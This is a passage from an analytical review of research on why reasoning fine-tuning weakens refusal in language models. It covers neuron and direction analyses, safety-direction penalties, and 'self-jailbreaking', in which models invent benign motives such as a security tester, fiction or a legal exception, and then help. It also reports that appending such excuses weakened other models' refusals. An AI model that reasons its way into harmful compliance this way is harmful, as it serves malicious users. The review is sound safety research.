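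Choosing a parent for comparison is also a problem for models trained by reinforcement learning. Yong and Bach list reinforcement learning as the only reasoning training for two of their models. One is Nemotron, but they point out that Nvidia started from an R1 distill. Its compliance with harmful requests might therefore come from the earlier distillation, and comparing it with Qwen2.5-Instruct can't separate the effects of the two stages. The other, UniReason-Qwen3-14B-RL, was trained on maths problems, and Yong and Bach give its starting point only as "Qwen3", which could mean a base or a chat-trained checkpoint. Its high ASR would show a loss of refusal if the parent was chat-trained, but wouldn't settle whether there was a loss if the parent was the base.

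According to Yong and Bach, an early paper, *SafeChain*, found that reasoning models became substantially safer when the experimenters forced them not to think before answering. Both conditions used the same weights, so the difference can't come from choosing the wrong comparison model. The finding seems to conflict with the claim by Li and colleagues that reasoning improves safety, although their safest models had training that the R1 distills lacked. Suppressing the chain of thought shows how much the reasoning contributes to harmful answers in a given model, but even without thinking, that model might still refuse less than its parent.

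## The case that reasoning training weakens safety representations

Fine-tuning on 1,000 science, maths and puzzle problems made s1.1-7B answer most of the harmful requests that its parent model refused. One explanation is that reasoning and safety depend on some of the same parts of the network, so training that changes those parts to improve reasoning also weakens refusal, even though the data contain nothing harmful.

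Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Backfires*, named the effect *reasoning-induced misalignment* and looked for individual neurons that reasoning and safety share. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, argue that the direction for good reasoning points partly away from the direction for refusing, so moving a model forward along one moves it slightly backward along the other. If either account is right, a reasoning model's safety representations should differ measurably from those of its parent model, and preventing the change should preserve refusal.

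### Forgetting after harmless fine-tuning

Qi and colleagues reported an older, more general form of this idea in 2024: fine-tuning an aligned chat model on harmless data can erode its refusals. Yong and Bach, drawing on several earlier papers, attribute this to *catastrophic forgetting*, the loss of an old skill while a network learns a new one. Fine-tuning alters weights that refusal depends on, and harmless data give the model no practice at refusing. This explanation doesn't require a special link between reasoning and safety, so anyone claiming one has to show that reasoning data damage refusal more than other data do, or in a different way.

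Fine-tuning on reasoning data doesn't always weaken refusal more than fine-tuning on general instructions. In *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026), Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct still refused 97.8% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with worked solutions, but only 49.6% after the same fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of general instructions and answers. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, however, lost a substantial share of its refusals after training on GSM8K. *RefusalGuard* (2026) also found that GSM8K training weakened safety in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, though less than training on harmful data did.

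### Maths training in eight models

Some of Yan and colleagues' findings involve no training. Qwen3 models can answer with or without a chain of thought, and turning the chain of thought on raised the share of harmful answers at all four sizes tested, for example from 7.63% to 23.12% in Qwen3-32B. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, made the same comparison on smaller Qwen3 models and found increases of 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points. Yan and colleagues also raised the rate by starting the model's reasoning with a sentence that encouraged shortcuts. None of these comparisons changes the weights, so they can't show that training damaged a safety representation.

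For the training experiments, Yan and colleagues fine-tuned eight chat or reasoning models, four of them mixture-of-experts models. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. Before and after training, each model answered HEx-PHI, a set of 300 harmful requests in ten categories. GPT-4.1 scored every answer from 1 to 5, and the *misalignment rate* is the share that scored 3 or higher.

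The rate rose by about 5 points on average after training on GSM8K, and by about 1 point after training on MATH401, which is bare arithmetic, or Math500, which has shorter chains of reasoning. Yan and colleagues conclude that harder problems do more damage. But in Qwen3-4B, the model they studied most closely, the rate rose more after bare arithmetic (12.17 points) than after GSM8K (8.70 points).

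They also built two useful controls. One keeps the GSM8K stories but asks questions the model can answer by copying a phrase from the story. The other starts from longer solutions written by a language model. GPT-4o-mini edited one copy to remove bad reasoning habits, such as seeking confirmation for a first guess, and another copy to add them, without changing the final answers. The table shows the change in misalignment rate, in percentage points.

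| Model | GSM8K | Copying control | Long solutions, habits removed | Long solutions, habits added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +8.70 | −2.18 | −5.69 | +22.17 |
| Phi3.5-Mini | +5.75 | −0.55 | −6.77 | +21.27 |
| Mistral-7B | +11.28 | +7.16 | +0.30 | +7.66 |
| OLMo2-1B | +0.29 | −4.77 | +1.00 | +0.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | −0.05 | −3.66 | −2.07 | +21.07 |
| Phi3.5-MoE | 0.00 | −5.32 | −0.65 | +5.73 |
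| Mixtral-8x7B | +16.64 | +13.31 | +29.20 | +36.00 |
| OLMoE-7x1B | −0.42 | −4.39 | −0.72 | +4.63 |

(Elsewhere the paper gives slightly different GSM8K figures for Phi3.5-MoE and Mixtral, +0.67 and +14.18.)

Training on GSM8K clearly increased misalignment in only four of the eight models, and in the two from Mistral most of the increase also appeared after the copying control. However, every model was more misaligned after GSM8K than after copying, by 3.3 to 10.9 points, which is better support for the theory. Some of that difference may arise because the copying answers are single short sentences, which may have changed the weights less.

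The results for long solutions are evidence against the simplest version of the theory, that better reasoning displaces safety. If that were true, long and careful solutions should have displaced it too, but the misalignment rate fell in five models when GPT-4o-mini had removed the bad habits. Yan and colleagues therefore blame the habits, not the length. But GPT-4o-mini was also told to inject a "misbehavior style", with examples such as overconfidence and after-the-fact rationalisation. The resulting data contain no harmful content, but they aren't ordinary maths. A model trained on them may have learned a general carelessness that carries over to harmful requests.

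### Neurons that serve both purposes

To find the neurons that refusal depends on, Yan and colleagues paired each HEx-PHI request with a copy that ended by stating an openly malicious purpose. Models refuse the copies much more often, and in Qwen3-4B the misalignment rate fell from 22.94% to 5%. They recorded the activations in the feed-forward layers for both versions, ranked the neurons by how much more active they were on the copy, and kept those that ranked highly across the pairs.

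Setting these "safety-critical" neurons to zero raised the misalignment rate by 13.26 points on average, while zeroing the same number of random neurons lowered it by 2.19. Maths accuracy fell by 18.19 points with the safety-critical neurons zeroed and by 7.32 with the random ones. This is direct evidence that safety and maths rely on some of the same neurons, but weaker evidence that the two are specially linked. The selection favours neurons with large activations, which may matter for many tasks, so random neurons aren't a fair comparison. Testing other skills, such as translation or factual recall, would show whether maths suffers more than they do.

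To measure what happens during training, Yan and colleagues introduced the *reciprocal activation shift* (RAS). Let a₀ be a neuron's activation before fine-tuning and a₁ its activation afterwards. The first formula sums over the neurons whose activation fell on safety prompts, and the second over those whose activation rose on maths prompts:

δ_safe = (1/n) Σ | a₀ (a₀ − a₁) / a₁ |

δ_math = (1/n) Σ | a₁ (a₁ − a₀) / a₀ |

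RAS = 2 · δ_safe · δ_math / (δ_safe + δ_math)

RAS is a harmonic mean, so it is high only when both shifts are large. Shifts of 4 and 4 give an RAS of 4, but shifts of 1 and 7 give only 1.75. RAS can be high even if no single neuron switched from safety to maths, because the neurons whose activation fell on safety prompts may be different from those whose activation rose on maths prompts.

In all four dense models (those without a mixture of experts), training on the solutions with added bad habits produced a higher RAS than training on the cleaned ones. Yan and colleagues also measured RAS at eight checkpoints of GSM8K training. RAS correlated with the change in misalignment at 0.89 in Qwen3-4B and at 0.65 on average across the four dense models. The average correlation was 0.06 for RAS computed on random neurons and 0.23 for KL divergence.

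These correlations are less impressive once RAS is split into its parts. Growth on maths prompts alone has an average correlation of 0.54 with misalignment, while shrinkage on safety prompts alone averages 0.08, and in Qwen3-4B it is −0.46. If training were weakening a safety representation, the shrinkage on safety prompts should correlate with misalignment. With eight checkpoints from one run, almost any two quantities that grow steadily during training will correlate.

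### Opposed directions

Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Instruct models of 3 and 7 billion parameters, each on 10,000 examples from AM-DeepSeek, a corpus of maths, code and general problems with long chains of thought from a teacher model. Their "base" models are therefore the chat-trained parents of the fine-tuned models, not siblings. The rate of harmful answers on HEx-PHI, as judged by GPT-4o-mini, rose from 10.0% to 20.3% in the 3B model and from 13.3% to 25.3% in the 7B model. The fine-tuned models still gave no harmful answer to roughly 75% to 80% of the requests. The paper's introduction describes refusal as falling from over 90% to chance, but only the accuracy of a probe fell that far.

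To find the *safety direction*, Zhu and colleagues took 520 harmful prompts and followed each with either a fixed refusal or the beginning of a compliant answer. They recorded the parent model's activation at the last token and subtracted the average for compliance from the average for refusal. Both averages use the same prompts, so the direction captures the difference between refusing and complying, not the harmfulness of the request. It may also reflect the wording of the refusal, which never varied, as they acknowledge.

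The *reasoning direction* is the difference between average activations on correct and incorrect solutions to maths and science problems, averaged over four sources. The correct solutions came from reference answers and the incorrect ones from the model, so the direction may partly reflect the difference in style between textbook prose and the model's own.

To compare the reasoning direction R with the safety direction S at each layer, they used a *whitened* cosine:

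cos_w(R, S) = RᵀΣ⁻¹S / √[(RᵀΣ⁻¹R)(SᵀΣ⁻¹S)]

Σ describes how activations vary across prompts. Dividing by it stops a few highly variable dimensions from making unrelated directions look similar. The cosine was negative from layer 10 onward in the 3B model and from layer 4 onward in the 7B model. Its absolute value averaged about 0.13 in the layers that mattered most for the later analysis, though the cosine reached −0.75 near the output of the 7B model.

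A cosine of −0.13 indicates weak coupling. Zhu and colleagues agree that most of the change from reasoning training falls outside the safety direction, and they base their argument on the consistent sign. But the estimate is unreliable because they calculated Σ from only 600 prompts in spaces of 2,048 and 3,584 dimensions. The prompts provide no information about most of those dimensions, and the formula gives the most weight to the dimensions in which the prompts didn't vary.

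The benchmark scores are another difficulty for the theory, which concerns what happens when reasoning improves. The models learned to write long chains of thought, but their results hardly improved. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, the 3B model went from 29.7% to 28.6% and the 7B model from 33.3% to 35.7%. Scores on AIME, a maths competition, mostly changed by less than their variation between runs.

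### Finding the layers that changed

Zhu and colleagues then asked where in the network fine-tuning had changed the handling of harmful prompts in particular. They used *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), which compares two models' activations on the same prompts and equals 1 when the prompts have the same pattern of similarities to one another in both. The quantity of interest is the ratio

r = (1 − CKA on harmful prompts) / (1 − CKA on harmless prompts)

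and a value above 1 means that harmful prompts changed more. At layer 23 of the 3B model, the CKA was 0.819 on harmful prompts and 0.920 on harmless ones, so r is about 2.3. The ratio peaked in layers 20 to 26 of the 3B model and, less sharply, in layers 15 to 19 of the 7B model, where it lay between 1.25 and 1.50.

A probe for distinguishing harmful from harmless requests stayed about 98% accurate after fine-tuning. A second probe, for predicting whether the model would refuse, did no better after fine-tuning than always guessing the more common outcome. Even in the parent model, it beat that baseline only slightly at some layers (92.3% against 91.7% at layer 18 of the 3B model), because the parent complied with too few requests for the probe to learn much. Zhu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning damages the model's decision about whether to refuse, but not its ability to recognize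 harm.

They measured the shift itself as a *displacement*, the change in activation projected on the safety direction:

d = (h_fine-tuned − h_parent) · Ŝ

A negative d means movement toward compliance. In the 7B model, d averaged −7.08 over layers 15 to 19. In the 3B model, positive and negative values nearly cancelled over layers 20 to 26, leaving an average of −0.013. The 3B result fits poorly with the idea that reasoning pushes activations steadily away from refusal, because harmful answers doubled in that model too.

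Across prompts, displacement correlated with the change in harmfulness score at 0.475 in the 3B model and 0.277 in the 7B model. Zhu and colleagues take this to mean that prompts pushed further from refusal got more harmful answers. But movement toward compliance is negative, so their reading would require a negative correlation if they calculated the change as the fine-tuned model's score minus the parent's. The paper doesn't state the order of subtraction. The correlations also cover only the prompts whose scores changed, which were 99 of 300 for the 3B model and 97 of 300 for the 7B model.

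### Holding the activations still

The *safety-direction penalty* (SDP) turns this analysis into an experiment. It adds a term to the ordinary fine-tuning loss L_CE:

L = L_CE + γ · (1/|M|) · Σ d²

The sum is over a chosen set M of layers, and γ controls how strongly movement in either direction along Ŝ is penalized. The training examples are the same reasoning problems as before. If the model still refuses after training that keeps activations from moving along the safety direction, then that movement was part of what weakened refusal.

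| Model | Harmful answers (HEx-PHI) | Safety knowledge (SafetyBench) | GPQA | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B parent | 10.0% | 69.1% | 29.7% | 4.2% | 0.4% |
| 3B fine-tuned | 20.3% | 57.9% | 28.6% | 5.8% | 4.2% |
| 3B with SDP | 10.0% | 69.6% | 25.9% | 3.8% | 2.5% |
| 7B parent | 13.3% | 79.5% | 33.3% | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| 7B fine-tuned | 25.3% | 76.5% | 35.7% | 10.8% | 7.5% |
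| 7B with SDP | 11.3% | 79.4% | 31.3% | 15.0% | 9.6% |

The test succeeds on these scores, though the GPQA score drops by a few points. The details make it much less clear what the penalty did.

In the 7B model, the penalty reduced harm almost entirely by making the model think less often. The parent never opened a chain of thought, while the fine-tuned model opened one for 60% of the harmful requests. With SDP this fell to 18%, but answers that followed a chain of thought were about as harmful as before (42%, against 39%). Multiplying the rates shows that these answers contributed about 23.5 points of the fine-tuned model's 25.3% harm rate, and about 7.6 points of the 11.3% rate with SDP.

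The 3B model, by contrast, reasoned before every answer. The judge counted 270 of its 300 responses as refusals, but when Zhu and colleagues sorted the responses by type, they found that 181 of those 270 contained repetitive loops of reasoning, and 56 of those loops included some harmful content. Only 89 were refusals without such loops, so the judge's count overstates how much safety was restored.

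Zhu and colleagues chose which layers to penalize by trial and error, judging their attempts partly by HEx-PHI, the benchmark on which they report the final result. In the 3B model, they first penalized layers 20 to 26, where the CKA ratio peaked. Displacement in those layers fell to nearly zero, but the harmful rate stayed at 18.7%. They found that later layers were still moving and extended the penalty to layers 19 to 32, which lowered the rate to 10.0%. In the 7B model, extending the penalty to layer 23 raised the rate from 11.3% to 19.3%.

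Strengthening the penalty did not steadily lower the 3B model's harmful rate, and the weakest penalty worked best. The rate was 7.7% at γ = 0.01, 10.3% at 0.05, 18.0% at 0.1, 10.0% at 0.5, 9.3% at 1 and 13.3% at 5. Rescoring the same responses with the judge changed the rate by about half a point, so judge noise can't explain the swings, but differences between training runs might. The paper also lists no training run with a penalty along a random direction, so it is hard to know whether the safety direction matters or whether any constraint on these layers would have worked.

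*Anchoring Refusal Direction* (Du, Fan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper, gives firmer support. It computes the refusal direction in the usual way, as the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless prompts, and finds that this direction rotates during fine-tuning in Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen2 7B, most of all in the first epoch. The paper's method, ProCon, penalizes changes in each training token's projection onto the original direction at every layer. The version below applies a strong penalty at the start of training and then removes it. The figures are average attack success rates over two sets of plain harmful requests and four kinds of jailbreak.

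| Model | Parent | Fine-tuned | With ProCon | With ProCon and 1,000 safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 6.12% | 61.18% | 20.49% | 12.88% |
| Llama-3 8B | 5.73% | 71.30% | 37.88% | 9.15% |
| Qwen2 7B | 18.91% | 69.09% | 33.52% | 17.58% |

The penalty kept the direction closer to its original orientation without reducing accuracy on reasoning problems. Harmfulness returned almost to the parent model's level on plain requests from AdvBench, one of the sets. Llama-3's average harmfulness score there, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 1.11 before training, 2.64 after training without the penalty, and 1.13 after training with it. Most of the remaining damage appeared under jailbreaks.

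Movement along the refusal direction is therefore plausibly part of the cause, but probably not all of it. In Llama-3, a rival method called SWAT lowered the average to 31.37% without using a refusal direction. SWAT shifts more of the learning onto parts of the network that affect safety less. Du and colleagues also mixed 6,659 reasoning examples with 10,000 general ones from Alpaca, so the result isn't specific to reasoning. In a separate run on GSM8K alone, though, Llama-2's rate still rose from 6.12% to 51.40%.

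### Damage to the signal, or a new response to it

A model uses its activation at the end of a prompt to produce the next word. The Qwen2.5 parents usually began a refusal at that point, while the fine-tuned models often began a chain of thought. The activation would therefore change even if the model's assessment of the request were intact. The CKA ratio, the displacement and the refusal probe could all reflect this change in how the response begins. In the toy model from earlier, a raised threshold or a decision made later in the reasoning might produce much the same measurements as a weakened score.

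The correlation between displacement and harm can't settle the question either, because the safety direction comes from a contrast between refusing and complying. One would generally expect activations to move toward the compliant end in any model that is about to comply, whatever the reason.

The best evidence of a weakened signal comes from an appendix to Yan and colleagues' paper. After GSM8K training, harmful and harmless inputs were harder to tell apart in Qwen3-4B. In the later layers, the average probe score at the empty space where a chain of thought would go fell by 44%, from 0.336 to 0.188. They measured this with thinking turned off, so the change can't come from the model preparing to think. However, the result covers only one model and conflicts with the 98% accuracy of Zhu and colleagues' harm probe. Different methods may explain some of the conflict. Zhu and colleagues trained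 a new classifier on each model, which could find the signal even if its direction had changed. Yan and colleagues' score depends on how strongly activations line up with a single vector.

In Zhu and colleagues' breakdown of responses, the fine-tuned models gave harmful answers far more often when they used a chain of thought. The 3B model's answers were harmful 41.7% of the time with a chain of thought and 1.9% without one. For the 7B model, the rates were 39.2% and 4.2%. This suggests that fine-tuning did not damage refusal in general, since general damage should have affected the answers without a chain of thought as well. The comparison isn't controlled, though, because the model may skip the chain of thought on the requests that are easiest for it to refuse. Forcing the same model to answer every request both ways would remove that doubt.

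### Where the effect fails to appear

Zhu and colleagues count a case as reasoning-induced misalignment only if safety gets worse while reasoning holds steady or improves. They looked in several other settings and report finding no such cases.

| Model and training data | Harmful answers, before → after | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B on MetaMathQA | 10.0% → 12.7% | fell |
| Gemma 3 4B on AM-DeepSeek | 12.7% → 5.0% | AIME fell, GPQA unchanged |
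| Ministral 3 3B on AM-DeepSeek | 34.0% → 30.7% | fell sharply |
| Qwen2.5-14B on AM-DeepSeek, run 1 | 7.0% → 6.3% | GPQA rose, AIME fell |
| Qwen2.5-14B on AM-DeepSeek, run 2 | 7.0% → 4.7% | GPQA rose, AIME mixed |

AM-DeepSeek training raised the rate of harmful answers in the two Qwen models where the effect first appeared, but not in any of the other models tested. Gemma's and Ministral's scores on SafetyBench did fall, Ministral's from 68.5% to 35.8%. But SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test, and the models had to reply with only a number within 16 tokens. A model that has learned to begin with a long chain of thought could score poorly without having lost any knowledge of safety.

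Latif and colleagues also found that VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, produced more unsafe outputs than Qwen2.5-3B, which they identify as its parent. On 200 harmful prompts with eight responses each, 15.4% of VibeThinker's outputs were unsafe, compared with 10.5% of the parent's. They say the evidence for a tension between completing tasks and refusing doesn't identify a causal mechanism.

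Training on MetaMathQA, which contains step-by-step maths solutions without marked chains of thought, raised the 3B model's harmful rate by under 3 points, compared with 10 for AM-DeepSeek. This comparison comes closest to testing whether long reasoning has a distinct effect, but the two corpora also differ in subject and length, so the chain-of-thought format is only one possible reason for the gap.

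The 14B model's results suggest the same reason. After training on AM-DeepSeek, it opened a chain of thought for one of the 300 harmful requests and for none of the maths and science problems. It kept refusing, but it hadn't learned to write the chains of thought that accompanied nearly all the harm in the smaller models. Its results therefore can't show whether a larger network keeps reasoning and safety more separate.

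## The case that harm is still recognised but compliance grows stronger

Zhu and colleagues' fine-tuned Qwen models gave most of their harmful answers after a chain of thought, although a probe could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones about 98% of the time. These findings could also mean that the models still recognise harmful requests but have become more willing to help, and that their own reasoning then makes a request seem less harmful than it did at first.

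Yong and Bach give the most detailed account of this kind. They studied s1.1-7B, which was fine-tuned from a chat model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They don't explain why training on science and maths problems would make a model more likely to comply with harmful requests. One plausible reason is that the training examples all work towards an answer, so the model is trained to solve whatever it receives and never to decline.

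The toy model from the first section shows how greater readiness and self-persuasion could work together. A typical harmful prompt has a score of 3, and the parent refuses above 1.5. Suppose that reasoning training raises the threshold to 2.5 and that an excuse in the chain of thought lowers the score by 1. If the reasoning model had to answer immediately, it would still refuse, since 3 exceeds 2.5. After making the excuse, it would help, because the prompt's score would drop to 2. The parent would refuse in both cases, since both scores exceed 1.5. This would explain why *SafeChain* found reasoning models safer when they couldn't think before answering, and Yong and Bach interpret that result similarly.

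### Self-jailbreaking

A model is *self-jailbreaking* when it reasons its way out of refusing in its chain of thought, without any trick or false context from the user. In one of Yong and Bach's cases, s1.1-7B responded to a request about payment-card theft by noting that this was a serious crime. It then speculated that the user might be a security professional testing a shop's defences, though the user had mentioned no such purpose, and went on to help. In other cases, models assumed that a request was hypothetical, fictional or educational, cited a possible benefit of helping, or suggested that the user might live in a country with different laws.

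The models probably didn't copy these excuses from their reasoning data. Yong and Bach searched s1.1's training set for the phrases that self-jailbreaking models used most, such as "maybe the user" and "hypothetical", and found none. The parent model's pretraining data presumably included such phrases, so fine-tuning may have taught s1.1 to write out its reasoning without supplying the arguments.

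Yong and Bach used GPT-5 to count cases of self-jailbreaking by labelling the sentences in each chain of thought. They checked its labels against 250 chains, containing nearly 8,300 sentences, that they had labelled by hand. Of the chains GPT-5 flagged as containing self-jailbreaking, 93.9% did contain it, and GPT-5 flagged 93.0% of all the chains that contained it.

### What the models still recognise

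In more than 85% of self-jailbreaking cases, the chain of thought correctly described the request as harmful or illegal. This figure is less informative than it looks, because the instructions given to GPT-5 defined self-jailbreaking as rationalisation by a model that "clearly understands that the request is harmful". A chain of thought that never mentioned harm was therefore less likely to count as a case.

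Yong and Bach also tested directly whether the models recognise harm. After each StrongREJECT prompt, they added a question asking whether the prompt was safe or unsafe (unethical or potentially harmful). The reasoning models correctly answered "unsafe" 95% to 99% of the time. The published results cover three of the study's nine models: an s1.1 model, the Llama distill and Phi-4-mini-reasoning, a small Microsoft model.

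Every StrongREJECT prompt is harmful, so a model that labelled every prompt unsafe would score 100%. The test would also need harmless prompts, preferably ones that sound dangerous, to show that the models can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

Classifying a request as harmful when asked is also different from using that judgement unasked. Unlike an ordinary request, the added question makes assessing harm the whole task and specifies what to look for. A base model might do well on the same test without having learned to refuse, since pretraining text contains plenty of information about what is illegal or cruel. High accuracy is therefore good evidence that reasoning training hasn't erased the knowledge, but only weak evidence that the knowledge still reaches whatever part of the network produces refusals.

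A chain of thought that mentions harm is a poor guide to what the model will do next. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) found that a linear probe on activations from the chain of thought was better at predicting whether a reasoning model's answer would be safe than human annotators or GPT-4.1 reading the text. The probe could make good predictions well before the reasoning ended. If the outcome is partly predictable that early, some of the model's later excuses for complying may justify a choice it was already likely to make.

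Measurements inside models give more direct evidence that models still recognise harm, but the results are mixed. The harm signal survived fine-tuning in experiments by Zhu and colleagues and by Zhao and colleagues, but Yan and colleagues found that it weakened in Qwen3-4B.

### Two directions from the parent model

Yong and Bach measured readiness to help and perceived harm with two separate directions. They gave the Qwen parent 100 safety-related questions under five pairs of contrasting system prompts. The questions came from XSTest, a benchmark of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process.

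For the *compliance direction*, one prompt in each pair told the model always to help and the other told it always to decline. For the *perceived-harmfulness direction*, the model had to classify each question as safe or unsafe, with one prompt telling it to treat every request as harmful and the other as benign. Yong and Bach kept only the responses that followed the system prompt. At each layer l, they averaged the activations over the response tokens and computed the difference in means, v_l. This vector points towards helping for compliance and towards the verdict "unsafe" for perceived harmfulness.

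They used the parent because it followed the system prompts better than s1.1-7B did. The projection score for an activation h_l is

score_l = ⟨h_l, v_l⟩ / ‖V‖

where the numerator is a dot product and V is the vector formed by joining the directions from every layer end to end.

The compliance and harmfulness directions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.1. Yong and Bach adapted Zhao and colleagues' test by asking the model to help classify whether a harmful request could cause harm. The model replied that it couldn't assist when they subtracted the compliance direction, and that the request was safe when they subtracted the harmfulness direction. The harmfulness direction therefore captures more than reluctance. It may partly encode the wording of the verdict, though, because it was derived by contrasting responses that say "unsafe" with responses that say "safe".

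### Readiness to comply before the reasoning begins

s1.1-7B had a much higher compliance score on StrongREJECT than its parent at the last token of the prompt, before any reasoning, and the scores diverged in the later layers. Yong and Bach describe the score as strongly positive in s1.1-7B and highly negative in the parent, but the vertical axis of their graph appears to run from −40 to 0, which would make the s1.1-7B score less negative rather than positive.

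The sign matters less than the gap, because zero has no special meaning on this scale. If activations along an axis average 10 in responses that comply and 4 in responses that refuse, the neutral point is 7, so a score of 5 is positive but closer to refusal. The sign of the harmfulness scores can also mislead. When Yong and Bach computed the harmfulness direction from response tokens, as in their main analysis, StrongREJECT prompts had negative scores, which would suggest that the models represented them as safe. When they computed the direction from prompt tokens, the scores for both models were highly positive.

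Yong and Bach divide the scores at every layer by the same number, so layers with longer vectors tend to produce larger scores. The scores might diverge in later layers partly because of this difference in scale, as well as a change in where the network handles compliance.

The scores, like Zhu and colleagues' measurements, may also reflect what each model is about to write. At this point the parent model usually begins a refusal, while s1.1-7B often restates the request as its own problem ("I need to figure out how to").

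A more basic problem with using the compliance score to choose between explanations is that the compliance direction runs from refusing to helping, so greater compliance and weaker refusal are the same movement along it. Zhu and colleagues' safety direction contrasts the same two behaviours with the opposite sign. They interpret movement toward compliance as damage to safety, whereas Yong and Bach interpret it as a more compliant persona. In the toy model, steering harmless requests would distinguish a raised threshold from a weakened refusal signal. Yong and Bach didn't run this test; their steering experiments used only chains of thought that already contained an excuse for a harmful request.

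### What an excuse changes

Yong and Bach also tracked both scores through the chain of thought. In one case, s1.1-7B was asked to help with hate propaganda. It wrote that this was illegal in many places, then that the user might want something educational, be curious or be writing a story. Perceived harmfulness fell and compliance rose as it added these excuses, and the final answer included both a warning and instructions. Perceived harmfulness fell at the same key sentences whether the harmfulness direction came from response tokens or prompt tokens, so the fall is more reliable than the sign of the score before the reasoning starts.

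They then ran a controlled comparison on 102 hand-annotated cases. Whenever GPT-5 flagged a sentence as self-jailbreaking, they paused the model and regenerated that sentence until GPT-5 no longer flagged it. The preceding text was the same for the original and the replacement, so any difference in the scores came from the sentence itself. The table shows how much each score changed from before the sentence to after it, by type of excuse.

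| Sentence | Change in compliance | Change in perceived harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Self-jailbreaking | +3.1 ± 0.8 | −2.9 ± 0.4 |
| Regenerated replacement | −0.2 ± 0.7 | +0.1 ± 0.5 |
| Assumes benign intent | +2.8 ± 0.7 | −4.1 ± 0.5 |
| Assumes a hypothetical situation | +4.4 ± 0.9 | −3.5 ± 0.6 |
| Finds a positive outcome | +3.2 ± 0.8 | −3.3 ± 0.4 |
| Speculates about a legal exception | +2.6 ± 0.9 | −1.9 ± 0.3 |
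| Assumes an educational purpose | +3.5 ± 0.7 | −3.1 ± 0.5 |
| Assumes a fictional scenario | +2.9 ± 1.0 | −3.0 ± 0.6 |

A negative number in the last column means the model perceived less harm. One passage in the paper uses the opposite sign, but the table is consistent with the paper's conclusions. Of the types of excuse, a legal exception lowered perceived harm the least, perhaps because an act can be legal somewhere and still do harm, while an innocent motive changes the request's purpose.

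The comparison shows that excuses change both scores, but it does not show that these changes cause the harmful answer, because it measured projections and not final answers. The scores could also change because a sentence about a student or a novelist has less harmful content than a sentence about a crime. If a direction tracked the content of recent text, the projection onto it would change even if later layers did not use it to determine whether the model helps.

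In another experiment, Yong and Bach appended self-jailbreaking sentences from s1.1-7B to StrongREJECT prompts and gave the modified prompts to models that normally refuse. The sentences weakened refusal in the Qwen parent and in models from other families, so they can affect answers as well as projections. However, a model may treat an excuse from the user differently from one in its own reasoning.

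This result also complicates the toy example, in which the parent would refuse even after the excuse. For at least some prompts, the excuse alone was enough to make the parent help. Reasoning training might therefore matter most because it leads the model to produce excuses, and a higher threshold might not always be necessary.

### Restoring refusal by steering

If lower perceived harm leads to the harmful answer, raising it again should restore refusal. Yong and Bach tested this by adding the harmfulness direction to the activations just after a self-jailbreaking sentence. Without steering, about 90% of the answers scored 3 out of 5 for harmfulness. With steering, refusals became more common as the steering strength increased. Subtracting the compliance direction also increased refusals.

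The researchers also set the steering strength at each layer in proportion to the model's own harmfulness score, to reverse the excuse's effect as directly as possible. In the hate-propaganda case, the model then raised concerns about illegal activity and refused. This method matches the proposed mechanism more closely than a fixed strength does, but the paper gives only one example of it.

These experiments show that s1.1-7B can still refuse after it has made an excuse, so training probably did not destroy its refusal mechanism. They are weaker evidence that the model helped because its perception of harm had dropped. Adding a harmfulness direction could make Zhao and colleagues' chat models refuse even harmless requests, so steering can induce refusal whether or not a model had underestimated the harm. Yong and Bach also do not report a comparison with random vectors of the same length,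 which would show how much of the effect is specific to these directions.

### Fifty safety examples

SAFE-s1.1-7B, a version of s1.1-7B that Yong and Bach retrained with 50 safety examples, offers a way to separate readiness to comply from self-persuasion. It refused more than 95% of StrongREJECT prompts. Three kinds of jailbreak had attack success rates of 14% to 17% on SAFE-s1.1-7B, compared with 85% to 92% on s1.1-7B.

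SAFE-s1.1-7B had a lower compliance score than s1.1-7B, but about 37% of its safe outputs still contained self-jailbreaking excuses. If that figure holds for StrongREJECT, where 4.9% of its answers were harmful, about 35% of all its responses there were safe despite containing an excuse. Even if every harmful answer also contained an excuse, about 88% of the responses with excuses would still be safe.

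So an excuse is rarely enough to make SAFE-s1.1-7B give a harmful answer. Yong and Bach conclude that safety training made the model less compliant and therefore robust to its own rationalisations. In the toy example, the threshold is back at 1.5, so a prompt whose score has dropped from 3 to 2 still gets a refusal. On this interpretation, readiness to comply affects the outcome more than perceived harm does. The result also suggests that monitoring a chain of thought for excuses would raise many false alarms.

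Perceived harm might still determine whether the model refuses, however, if the policy reasoning in the safety examples taught it to recognise the harm again before answering. In one published example, SAFE-s1.1-7B received a request about malware. Its reasoning included the possibility that the user was curious or studying the subject, then returned to the rules, and the model refused. Returning to the rules may have raised the perceived-harmfulness score again. One could test this by measuring the score between the excuse and the refusal. If the score stayed low and the model still refused, readiness to comply would be the better explanation.

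SAFE-s1.1-7B also helps with the earlier worry about what the compliance score measures. It writes a chain of thought like s1.1-7B but has a lower score, so the habit of thinking first can't explain the whole gap between s1.1-7B and its parent. The score might still reflect a difference in how the models begin their reasoning. The published chain from SAFE-s1.1-7B opens by describing the user's request, whereas those from s1.1-7B often open by starting on the task.

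### Refusal scores in the middle of reasoning

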